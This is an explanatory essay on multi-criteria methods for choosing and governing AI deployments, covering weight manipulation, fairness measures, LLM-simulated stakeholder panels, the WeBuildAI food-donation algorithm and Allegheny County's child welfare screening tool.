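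The agency may not need precise constants, because C has the highest weighted score as long as the advocates count for between 21 and 71 per cent of the total. D wins below that range and B wins above it. Someone still has to choose the figure, and the managers should not do it alone. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply voting theory to AI development and treat whether to use a system at all as the first decision that needs collective input. They propose that stakeholders' relative influence be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Their paper is conceptual and does not test such a council.

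### When beliefs and values are averaged separately

Suppose a group combines everyone's forecasts into one forecast, combines everyone's values into one set of values, and then chooses the best option. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that if the combined forecast respects unanimous beliefs and the procedure never picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, the forecast must come from a single person.

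Suppose a supplier offers the agency a new AI system to replace C. Nobody knows whether the new system will be strict or lenient with doubtful claims. The managers would gain from a strict system and the advocates from a lenient one, but each group expects the kind it dislikes.

| | Change in score if strict | Change in score if lenient | Chance that it is strict | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
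| Managers | +50 | −10 | 10% | −4 |
| Advocates | −10 | +50 | 90% | −4 |
| Average | +20 | +20 | 50% | +20 |

Both groups would rather keep C, but the averages recommend buying the new system.

One reply, roughly that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, is that the groups agree only by accident, since at least one of their forecasts must be badly wrong. They require the groups' joint decision to follow unanimous preferences only where these don't depend on conflicting beliefs. This weaker condition allows both beliefs and values to be averaged. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that a collective that also wants to update its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives must average values but combine probabilities by multiplying them. In this example, multiplying also gives a 50 per cent chance, so the recommendation stays the same.

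The agency's best response is to test the system on past cases before combining anything. Until then, if every group opposes a recommendation, the agency has good reason to stop and find out why.

### How far weights can move a ranking

In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues measured how far a dishonest person could shift a ranking by setting all the weights alone. Using 50 universities and six criteria from a well-known world ranking, they ran a computer model to find the best and worst rank each university could get under any possible weights. For each university, the model gives every rival a variable that equals 1 if the rival scores higher and 0 if it does not. The university's rank is the sum of these variables plus one, which the model minimizes or maximizes by changing the weights.

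One university could finish anywhere from 1st to 47th, while another always stayed in the top two. A second model calculated the smallest change from equal weights that would produce a chosen rank. It moved one university from 18th to 8th, mainly by putting 75 per cent of the weight on the number of papers published. Some targets were impossible, such as moving four universities from 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th to 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th.

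As a defence, Dong, Liu and colleagues recommend an ordered weighted average, which sorts each option's scores from best to worst and applies the weights to those positions. Under this method, the university that could range from 1st to 47th could range only from 1st to 10th. Ranges were also much narrower in simulations with random data.

This defence would be a poor fit for the benefits agency. D's two best scores are for waiting and cost, while B's are for denials and the gap, and the ordered average would give both pairs the same weights. The advocates could no longer say that wrongful denials matter more than money. The method resists manipulation largely by preventing people from expressing such priorities, which the agency wanted to know.

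In practice, a manipulator usually has to influence other people's weights. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) averages the weights of three hypothetical experts, who give ranges instead of exact figures. The manipulator pays for each shift outside those ranges. Getting one university ranked third costs nothing, because the experts' ranges already allow it.

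Vague answers therefore leave the analyst a lot of freedom. If the benefits agency knew the average weights on denials and cost only to within 0.15, an analyst could make B, C or D win by choosing weights within those limits. The analyst should report all three results instead of picking one set of weights.

Other researchers have extended these models. *An evolutionary strategic weight manipulation approach for multi-attribute decision making* (Dutta, Dao and colleagues) applies the idea to TOPSIS, which ranks options by how close they are to an ideal one. *Robust Strategic Weight Manipulation Model with an Application to Environmental Assessment* (Wang and Ji, 2023) applies it to environmental decisions.

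The university studies show what a manipulator who knew all the scores could do, but they don't measure how often real participants lie. The stakeholders who add objectives to favour one option and the Finnish politicians who keep their weights to themselves are at best weak evidence of lying. Lying about weights is also hard to prove, since someone who puts all the weight on cost may really care only about cost. *ThinkDecision* (2026), which presents software for group decisions, lists how to detect strategic answers by experts as an open question.

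### Fixing the rules early

The agency can make the result harder to steer by settling the criteria, limits and ends of the scales before anyone sees the estimates, and by collecting both groups' weights at the same time. Managers can't be sure that exaggerating their own weights will work if they don't know the advocates' weights, though they could probably guess them.

Hiding the estimates can make the weights meaningless, however, because swing weights make sense only if people know the ranges. But someone who has the whole consequence table can calculate the winner on a spreadsheet. One compromise is to set the ranges from plausible limits, say $10 million to $80 million a year, and ask for weights before revealing where each option falls, much as the Department of Energy did in 1986.

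The agency can also make lying embarrassing by publishing each group's weights in ordinary units. Managers who put all their weight on cost would have to tell claimants that they would not spend a dollar to prevent 1,200 wrongful denials a year.

### Medians in place of averages

Liu and colleagues point to gymnastics, where officials drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. The median goes further, because it ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The median of only two groups' answers is the same as their mean, so the agency would need to ask individuals instead.

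A committee could have two managers, two advocates and an official from another department, who gives weights of 0.25 to denials, 0.15 to the gap, 0.20 to waiting and 0.40 to cost. If everyone reports their weights honestly, C wins whether the committee uses means or medians. If both managers claim to care only about cost, D wins by 60 to 59.25 with mean weights. With the median weight on each criterion, rescaled to add up to 1, C still wins by 61.3 to 57.9, and no weights the two managers could report would make D win.

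But if a third manager replaces the official, the medians are the managers' own weights. D then wins by 75 to 62.5 with everyone answering honestly, whereas C would win by 64.3 to 53 if means were used. Medians limit the damage from an extreme answer but give a bare majority full control, so the choice of members matters even more.

### Reporting each group separately

The agency could also decline to combine the groups' scores. Huang (2022), in *Stakeholder Involvement in Decision Making*, uses multi-actor multi-criteria analysis, in which each group has its own criteria and weights. The result is a chart of each group's scores, with no overall ranking.

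This works well against the lies described above. The managers' honest order is D, C, B, A, which becomes D, C, A, B when they put all their weight on cost. The advocates' order is B, C, A, D whether they are honest or put all their weight on denials. Exaggeration that changed the averaged winner barely affects the separate rankings, and readers can see that C is second for both groups. But somebody still has to choose, and can do so without explaining how much each group counted.

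### Searching for weights that would change the winner

Everyone can use the same calculation as a manipulator to see how secure a result is. Starting from the agency's honest averaged weights, B would tie with C if 0.115 of the total weight moved from cost to denials, and D would tie with C if 0.138 moved from denials to cost. A would need a shift of about 0.23 to tie. Participants who have seen these figures will recognise a proposed change of weights that is just large enough to make the proposer's favourite win.

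Huang uses such a search to look for compromises by finding the smallest changes in each group's weights that would move an option up that group's ranking. Each group's change is the weight added plus the weight removed, so it can be at most 2.

In a study of city freight in Oslo, five groups compared six schemes. Receivers of goods ranked electric freight bikes first, but getting every group to rank them first would take changes totalling 3.25, including 1.33 for one group. Shared logistics in shopping centres required much smaller changes, so it became one of two candidates for further discussion.

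The Brussels study is less reassuring. Three groups ranked online shopping that uses spare delivery capacity first, and the other two ranked it last or second to last. Huang still calls it a good consensus solution, because a modest total change in the groups' weights would improve its position. The shopping centre owners did not attend the meeting, so their scores came from an earlier project report. Huang also acknowledges that adding up the changes can hide the fact that one group makes most of them. The benefits agency could use the search to find options worth discussing, but it should not press a group to change honest weights because the calculated change is small.

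### Independent analysts

An outside analyst has no favourite option, and so has less reason to skew the choices that participants rarely see, such as the shape of a value curve or the order of comparisons. But an analyst whom the managers choose and pay may still want to please them, so the claimants' organisations should have a say in the appointment.

Publishing the consequence table, the weights and every formula is a stronger safeguard because it lets each side rerun the analysis with its own assumptions, as Weiner and Quiggle did with the ranking of waste sites.

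## A simulated hospital choosing among ten diagnostic AI models

A deployer that doesn't know which method to trust can apply several to the same data and see whether the winner changes. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026), in the journal Array, did this for an imaginary medical institution choosing among ten diagnostic AI models that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the models with five methods under four sets of weights, producing 20 rankings, and then varied the weights to see how the rankings changed. They simulated the data and set the weights themselves, without asking any patients, doctors or managers.

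The five methods are the weighted sum (another name for the additive value model), PROMETHEE, the analytic hierarchy process, TOPSIS and VIKOR.

### Three more methods

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare criteria two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. A calculation turns the answers into weights, and further comparisons can score the options in the same way. The analyst also checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who calls cost three times as important as denials, and denials three times as important as the gap, should call cost nine times as important as the gap.

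TOPSIS compares each option with two hypothetical ones, one with the best result on every criterion and one with the worst. The analyst scales and weights the results, measures each option's distance from the hypothetical best (d⁺) and worst (d⁻), and ranks the options by d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻).

VIKOR (an acronym from Serbian) combines an option's total weighted shortfall from the best results, S, with its largest weighted shortfall on any single criterion, R. It usually gives the two equal influence, and the lowest Q wins:

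Q = ½ (S − Sₘᵢₙ)/(Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ) + ½ (R − Rₘᵢₙ)/(Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ)

*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) uses the analytic hierarchy process to weigh a model's fairness against its usefulness, and argues that repeated comparisons give more consistent and reliable weights than direct scoring. The 1991 experiment on nuclear waste sites gives reason to doubt that the weights are more reliable. Its ratio method asked much the same question and did poorly on everything except consistency and agreement with other methods.

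### The benefits agency's options under four methods

The benefits agency can make the same kind of comparison. This table shows which of its five options, including C with a review team, ranks first under each method. PROMETHEE II here counts every advantage in full. The analytic hierarchy process has no column because its last step is a weighted sum, so it would give the same result as the weighted sum if the weights and scores were the same.

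| Weights | Weighted sum | TOPSIS | VIKOR | PROMETHEE II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | C with a review team | C with a review team | C with a review team | B |
| Managers | D | D | D | D |
| Average of the two | C with a review team | C with a review team | C | C with a review team |

The odd PROMETHEE II result arises because the method gives B the full weight of the wrongful-denials criterion, half the total for the advocates, even though B has only ten fewer wrongful denials per 10,000 claims than C with a review team. The odd VIKOR result, which puts plain C ahead under the averaged weights, comes from the review team's $4 million, which makes cost a bigger weak point. That lead is small (0.08 to 0.13), and under VIKOR's usual rules the analyst would report both options.

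The choice of weights matters more than the choice of method. All four methods rank D first with the managers' weights, and none does with the advocates' weights. An agency's methods could therefore agree almost perfectly and still bring it no closer to settling the dispute between the two groups.

Agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because they all use the same table and the same weights. If the estimate of wrongful denials is wrong, the error enters every method's calculation. The methods also overlap, because VIKOR's total shortfall is the maximum possible additive score minus the actual additive score.

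With simulated data, how much the methods agree depends on how the analyst generated the figures. If ten models had random, unrelated scores on four criteria, about seven on average would not be dominated by any other, so the methods could differ widely in their choices. If the same models tended to be good at everything, most would be dominated and every method would pick from the same few. Olabanjo and Honenberger's exercise can therefore show how to make the comparison, but a real hospital can't use it to predict how often the methods will agree on the models it is offered.

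When methods disagree, *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) offers rules for choosing one based on the features of the problem. But its table describes TOPSIS and VIKOR identically, so the rules could not help the agency choose between those two methods, or decide between C with a review team and plain C. A method's popularity is not much of a guide either. *Popular MCDA Methods* argues that branding affects which methods people use, partly because a familiar name comes to mind easily.

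Software can already rank AI models in this way. *HugSelect* (2026) describes a tool for choosing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. The tool uses a weighted sum by default because that is simple to interpret. It scales figures such as the number of downloads between the lowest and highest among the candidates, so adding one extremely popular model could change the order of the others, as option F did for the agency. It also scores a suitable licence as 1 and an unsuitable one as 0. A suitable licence should instead be a minimum standard, because in a weighted sum a model that the user has no right to deploy could still come first if it scored well enough on other criteria.

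### Can fairness be one number?

Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of patients in one group and 5 per cent in another. In both groups, a diagnostic model catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 10% | 10% |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
| All patients flagged | 26% | 14% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 69% | 32% |

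The model is perfectly fair by the measures in the first two rows, but the last row shows that a positive result is right about twice as often for the first group, so patients in the second group will have many more needless biopsies for each case of disease found. No useful model can make all four rows equal as long as the disease is more common in one group. A hospital that puts "fairness" in a single column has to choose one of these rows, and that choice could determine which model ranks first.

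Honenberger directs a lab that works on this kind of problem, with projects on conflicts between incompatible fairness measures and on why proxies fail to match the values they stand for, according to Morgan State University's *Quantitative and Qualitative AI Ethics Lab (QQAEL)*. One way to handle the problem is to use more than one column. In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, the decision-maker sets separate priorities for two kinds of fairness: independence, which compares how many people in each group get a positive result (the third row), and separation, which compares error rates (the first two rows).

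Transparency is harder to measure because it has no natural unit. Honenberger, Waters and Mapp suggest using the share of a system's decisions that are transparent, which gives a number between 0 and 1. But somebody must first define what makes a single decision transparent, and that depends on who wants to understand it. A radiologist may want to know which part of a scan led to the diagnosis. A patient may want to know what would have led to a different one, and a regulator may care mostly about the training data.

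A model's explanations can also be clear but unstable, changing with any trivial edit to the patient's record. Kamal, Talbert and colleagues argue in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* that clinicians need reasoning that is both understandable and stable, and propose choosing clinical models on more than performance. Averaging clarity and stability into one score would hide the instability. A constructed scale with a written description of each level, like the one for communities near the waste sites, would at least let people see what a score of 3 means.

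### Does the additive model's condition hold?

*On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* explains that attempts to equalise most statistical measures of fairness across groups generally reduce overall predictive performance. This trade-off alone does not invalidate the additive model, because the independence condition concerns people's preferences, not which AI models are available. The condition requires, for example, that the rate at which someone would trade accuracy for lower cost stay the same whatever the level of transparency.

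Two extra errors per hundred patients may matter less with a transparent diagnostic model than with an opaque one, because a doctor who can see the reasons for a diagnosis may catch some of the mistakes. The hospital could account for this by measuring the errors that remain after a doctor reviews the result, instead of the model's own errors. Transparency would then need a separate score only for its other benefits, such as letting patients challenge a decision.

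Accuracy and fairness cause a different problem if fairness means the gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose one model is right for 95 per cent of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 85 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent and its gap is 10 points. A second model is right for 85 per cent of patients in both groups, so its gap is zero. If these are the only two options, the second wins whenever the gap gets more weight than accuracy, even though it is less accurate for the larger group and no more accurate for the smaller one.

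If the hospital uses a separate accuracy column for each group, the first model dominates the second and the problem disappears. The benefits agency's column for the gap in error rates has the same weakness and could be fixed the same way. People who object to inequality in itself might still want the gap in the table, but they should be asked about this case before they give the gap a weight.

### Setting limits before weights

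*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) tries to address such objections by starting from axiology, the philosophical study of values. It sorts values into three kinds. Intrinsic values, such as dignity, justice and privacy, matter for their own sake. Instrumental values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they help achieve. Relational values, such as trust and accountability, concern how people and institutions deal with each other. Under the framework, a deployer first excludes any option that violates a minimum standard on an intrinsic value, and only then compares the remaining options using a weighted sum.

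The framework's example compares two invented diagnostic systems on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

B wins in four of the five clinical settings. A wins, by 3.4 to 3.3, only in the emergency department, where accuracy has 70 per cent of the weight. If privacy and fairness share the remaining weight equally, A wins only when accuracy has more than about 67 per cent.

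This threshold depends on how the weights are defined. A is ahead by one point on accuracy, while B is ahead by two points on each of the other criteria. If people gave swing weights to those differences, A would win whenever accuracy received more than 50 per cent of the weight. Neither threshold is a meaningful measure of how much accuracy is worth until someone explains what a point of accuracy means, for instance in missed diagnoses per thousand patients.

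The example also sets no minimum standards, although these are the framework's main addition to an ordinary weighted sum. A minimum privacy score of 3 would rule out System A even in the emergency department. The formula's only remaining protection is that intrinsic values must have weights above zero, which 0.01 would satisfy. The framework comes with the caveats that its scores and weights are hypothetical and that a weighted sum may mislead when dignity is violated.

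Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026) describes another proposal, in which a group of physicians wants hospitals to score AI tools in five domains, including patient care and staff experience as well as price. A hospital would postpone deploying a tool if it couldn't say how the tool should affect patients, staff and quality. This modest requirement may do more good than a ranking, because a hospital can't apply weights to a consequence table it can't fill in.

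None of these proposals documents a hospital or public agency using such a method to decide on a real AI deployment. The axiology framework leaves trials in real institutional settings, such as hospital purchasing, to future work. No one yet knows, therefore, whether hospital staff and patients would find these rankings useful or accept the result.

### Language models in place of stakeholders

Asking real stakeholders for weights is slow, and some researchers have asked language models to play them instead. In *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (2024), GPT-4 played several "virtual experts" and made the comparisons for an analytic hierarchy process. The consistency ratio, which rises as comparisons contradict each other more, was well below the usual limit of 0.1, and the paper treats this as a sign that the judgments were reliably coherent. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy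 Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an expert-annotated benchmark to check the intermediate steps as well as the final choice.

Coherence is only a minimal requirement for weights, however, since a model's weights could be perfectly coherent and still be quite different from the priorities of the people it represents. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) ran two healthcare planning experiments with small models from the Qwen3.5 family and found that models can fail to meet even this requirement.

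In the first experiment, three copies of a model played an outpatient clinic's intake staff, doctor and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, gaps in the doctor's day and overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The initial ratings were sensible. When the clinic's description showed longer waits, all three roles rated waiting time as more important, and each role rated its own concern higher than the other roles did.

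The copies then discussed their ratings for three rounds. Boresta and colleagues measured whether each of three roles stood up for its own concern in each of four situations, and all 12 measures were clearly positive before the discussion. After the copies exchanged scores, only three were still positive and six had reversed. When they exchanged arguments too, one stayed positive and three reversed. Copies cited another's argument in about 96 per cent of valid turns in the later rounds, but only 9 per cent of turns mentioned the waiting time even when the clinic's waits were unusually long. The copies had mostly responded to each other, though a deployer who read the transcript might think they had persuaded each other about the clinic.

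Moving everyone's ratings towards the average preserved all 12 differences, as it always will, because it never changes who gave the higher rating. The discussion, which makes these panels look like real ones, preserved fewer.

### Choosing whatever comes first

In the second experiment, two models played a patient, a physician and an operations manager in an emergency department, and chose between pairs of plans for a minor injuries unit. One plan in each pair had shorter waits, and the other used fewer resources by opening the unit for fewer hours a week. Boresta and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders and inferred from the choices how much weight each role gave to waiting. The models had 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

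| Model and role | Chose the plan listed first | Same choice in both orders | Weight on waiting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, patient | 87% | 26% | 0.70 (0 to 1) |
| 9 billion, physician | 90% | 19% | 1.00 (0 to 1) |
| 9 billion, operations | 85% | 23% | 1.00 (0.55 to 1) |
| 27 billion, patient | 82% | 35% | 0.75 (0.71 to 1) |
| 27 billion, physician | 82% | 29% | 0.72 (0.67 to 1) |
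| 27 billion, operations | 69% | 61% | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) |

Someone who ignored the order would pick the first plan half the time. Always guessing the first plan predicted the smaller model's choices as accurately as a formula that also used the waiting times and opening hours. An interval from 0 to 1 means the choices fit a patient who cares only about waiting, only about opening hours, or about both in any proportion.

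Repeating a question with the plans in the same order gave the same answer 75 to 90 per cent of the time, so an analyst who tested reliability only by repetition would have missed most of the problem. In an easy test where one plan was better on both counts, the larger model always chose that plan, while the smaller one failed to do so in six of 30 cases. But on the trade-off questions used to derive the weights, the larger model still tended to favour whichever plan came first.

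Boresta and colleagues compared the plan that was best under the average weight with the plan whose worst score across the interval was best. The uncertainty affected the decisions, since the two plans differed in five of six cases. For the larger model's patient, the first plan kept the unit open for 74 hours a week, while the second kept it open for 56 and made the average wait only about a minute longer. The second, more cautious approach protects against picking the wrong weight within the interval, but it can't help if the choices don't reflect a stable preference.

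These were small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and larger ones may well be steadier. All three roles depended less on the order with a 27-billion-parameter model than with a 9-billion-parameter one, and the operations role improved the most. Even a steadier model's weights may not resemble those of real patients, and Boresta and colleagues did not test whether they do.

### Ten personas and one model

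Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced a whole workshop. One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played ten stakeholders choosing among four paths for Germany's energy system up to 2050. They included industry, unions, households and environmental groups. Each persona had its own weights, but all ten agreed on one set of scores. The value of path p was then

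V(p) = (1/10) Σᵣ Σ꜀ wᵣ꜀ sₚ꜀

where wᵣ꜀ is persona r's weight on criterion c and sₚ꜀ is the agreed score. Because the scores are shared, this is the same as averaging the ten sets of weights first. The industry persona began by stressing fast grid expansion, and the civil society persona stressed public acceptance. After discussion, the panel settled on a path that reaches net-zero emissions with a limited role for hydrogen.

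Ross and Ross keep full transcripts of all their workshops, more than 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how the panel reached a score. They also note that such a panel takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to rerun. But they report no comparison with a human panel, and they had told the personas to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050. A single model also played both sides in the compromise between industry and civil society.

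The outcome can also depend on which personas are included. Suppose the benefits agency simulates a panel of ten, using the advocates' and managers' weights and the original four options. D wins with two advocates and eight managers, C wins with three to seven advocates, and B wins with eight. Ross and Ross see being able to change the panel as an advantage, because it lets policymakers explore how different groups would affect the choice. That is a fair use, as long as the agency reports all three results and does not present one of them as what stakeholders want.

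Language models can more safely replace people in work that someone can check. They can suggest missing criteria, test whether a questionnaire is confusing, or rehearse a workshop. They may also help to estimate how options perform. Boresta and colleagues cite research in which models rated options in place of experts. Ordinary models were only moderately accurate, but further training brought them close to expert level. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had experts' ratings for comparison. An agency can check a simulated claimant's weights in this way only if it also asks real claimants. A simulated claimant also cannot consent to a bargain or sue if the agency breaks it.

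An agency that still wants to use simulated claimants could test them on a sample first. In the American survey of attitudes to AI in welfare, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept it. The agency could ask a model the same 36 questions, putting any that compare two options in both orders, and check whether its answers are closer to claimants' actual views than the non-claimants' guesses were.

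## Two public algorithms in Pittsburgh: food donations and child welfare

A computer can also record people's priorities and apply them to thousands of small decisions. A Pittsburgh food charity and a team of researchers tried this in a project published in 2019. By then, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, was using an algorithm to score reports of child maltreatment. The people in the food project agreed on their algorithm's purpose but differed over priorities. Some critics of the child welfare tool reject its purpose, and that objection is much harder to express as a numerical weight.

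### Who took part in the food project

The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from donors such as grocery stores. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, report that 20 per cent of recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations, often because dispatchers chose whichever was convenient. The charity wanted to share the food more evenly, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so reaching needier people could mean longer drives for volunteers.

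The project lasted a year and had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three charity staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen of the participants completed every individual session.

The people who eat the food did not take part because, Lee and colleagues explain, they generally know nothing about how the charity operates and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Speaking on others' behalf is a weak substitute, since Americans who had never claimed benefits misjudged what claimants would accept from an AI system. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

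### Learning each person's priorities

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary recipients, choosing which should get a donation. The recipients in each pair differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate, the size of the organisation and the weeks since its last donation. The list of factors drew on earlier research with the charity, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo describe in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*.

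A computer then fitted a model to each person's choices:

Uᵢ(x) = Σⱼ βᵢⱼxⱼ + noise

Here xⱼ is recipient x's level on factor j, scaled from 0 to 1, and βᵢⱼ is how much that factor matters to person i. The noise allows for inconsistency, so the person usually picks the recipient with the higher total but may pick the other when the totals are close. The computer adjusts the β values to fit the answers as closely as possible.

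This is an additive value model with straight-line scores, and each β works like a swing weight, except that nobody has to state it. Participants see actual amounts in every question, such as a 15-minute drive and a 40 per cent poverty rate, so they are less likely to judge "importance" in the abstract.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. Lee and colleagues tested these rules and the learned models on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83 per cent of their choices and the written rules matched 78 per cent. The learned models' match rate for individual participants ranged from 56 to 94 per cent, where guessing would average 50. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model to represent them.

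The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model learned from the pairs because she judged it closer to what mattered in practice. A food pantry director kept his written rules, even though they matched only 76 per cent of his choices, against 90 per cent for the learned model. He believed that policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions.

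### Letting the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m recipients, each one gets m − 1 points from every model that ranks it first, m − 2 from every model that ranks it second, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the highest total wins.

The table applies this to the benefits agency, with one vote for each group:

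| Option | Advocates' points | Managers' points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C with a review team | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C: AI decides clear cases | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B: AI advises, caseworkers decide | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D: AI decides all, human appeal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A: present process | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The count uses only the order of the options, so it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. It is the same calculation as PROMETHEE II with every advantage counted in full and with people in place of criteria, so rank reversals can happen here too.

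The managers could also gain by lying. If they ranked the options D, C, A, B and put C with a review team last, plain C, which they prefer, would win by 5 points to 4. Lee and colleagues think lying is unlikely to be a problem with food donations because each model votes on many matches that nobody can predict. That is a good argument about any single donation, but a pantry in a very poor neighbourhood would gain over time if its representative exaggerated how much poverty matters. The participants had different interests because their organisations served areas with poverty rates ranging from 5 to 53 per cent.

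All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Each group's members shared its votes equally, so one staff member had about as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. Participants justified the staff's larger share by saying that staff know the whole operation. Even most donors gave donors the fewest votes. Letting participants set the groups' relative influence is one option, although here the people who eat the food had no say in it.

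### Who would have received the food

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
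| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the dispatchers did, with shorter drives. On these measures, it did better on both need and distance, which had been expected to conflict.

This was a simulation, though. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation handles, but not for whether the organisation would have accepted the food or whether a volunteer would have agreed to drive. Lee and colleagues also compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice. A simple rule written by one employee might have done as well, so the results don't show how much the participants' priorities contributed.

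All participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it. Nearly all were glad that a dispatcher would still make the final choice, from a list of 12 suggestions. Staff also learned from the models that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One volunteer ended up trusting the charity less because its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

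The project's next step was to put the system into use, but it is unclear whether the charity ever did. The evidence for the system therefore still comes from the simulation and the interviews.

### Scoring reports about children

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a concern such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. The tool gives the report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a judge will remove a child from the home within two years. (Reports of physical or sexual abuse lead to an investigation whatever the score.)

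Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes how the score affects the decision whether to investigate. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), screeners had been investigating 48 per cent of the reports that the model rated lowest in risk, though only 1 per cent of those investigations led to foster care within two years. They had also dismissed a quarter of the reports it rated highest. When the county investigated these high-risk reports, half the children were in foster care within two years.

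In 2014 the county invited proposals for making better use of its data. It received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Development, technology and two evaluations cost about $1.2 million, a third of which went to the evaluations. The county held three early meetings with selected stakeholders and funders, then three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. The county says their feedback influenced the project throughout.

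Before the launch, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill wrote an ethical review, which appears in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Their main argument is that every way of screening reports makes mistakes, so the county should ask whether the tool makes fewer than the alternatives, and they conclude that it does. They accept that the data may contain racial bias, since Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. They consider this less worrying than in policing because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help. This second argument is weaker if families experience an investigation as a punishment.

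The county calls the review independent. However, its own list of the universities that won the contract includes those of both reviewers.

### What the evaluations found

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) summarizes a Stanford University team's comparison of about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The tool did not increase the proportion of children whom the county investigated, but more of those investigated turned out to need help. This improvement faded somewhat over time, and more so for Black children. The rates at which investigations led to cases became more similar for Black and white children, partly because the county opened more cases for white children.

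Some outcomes did not improve. Children aged four to six were slightly more likely to be reported again after the county dismissed a report about them, probably because it stopped requiring home visits for that age group when it introduced the tool. Screeners became no more consistent with each other, though the test covered only 11 of them and could have missed a modest change. They also often disagreed with the tool, and the county investigated only 61 per cent of the children whose scores were supposed to make an investigation mandatory.

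Later studies in the county's 2024 review are more favourable on race. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among children it investigated, the gap in removals from home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Other changes over those years may also have narrowed these gaps. A randomised trial, which can better isolate a tool's effect, found that a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, halved the racial gap in investigations.

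Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that following the Allegheny algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigations between Black and white children, which workers' own judgment reduced to 9 per cent. This appears to contradict the county's finding, but both can be true because the county compared screeners with and without the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. Together, the findings suggest that the county was right to let people overrule the score.

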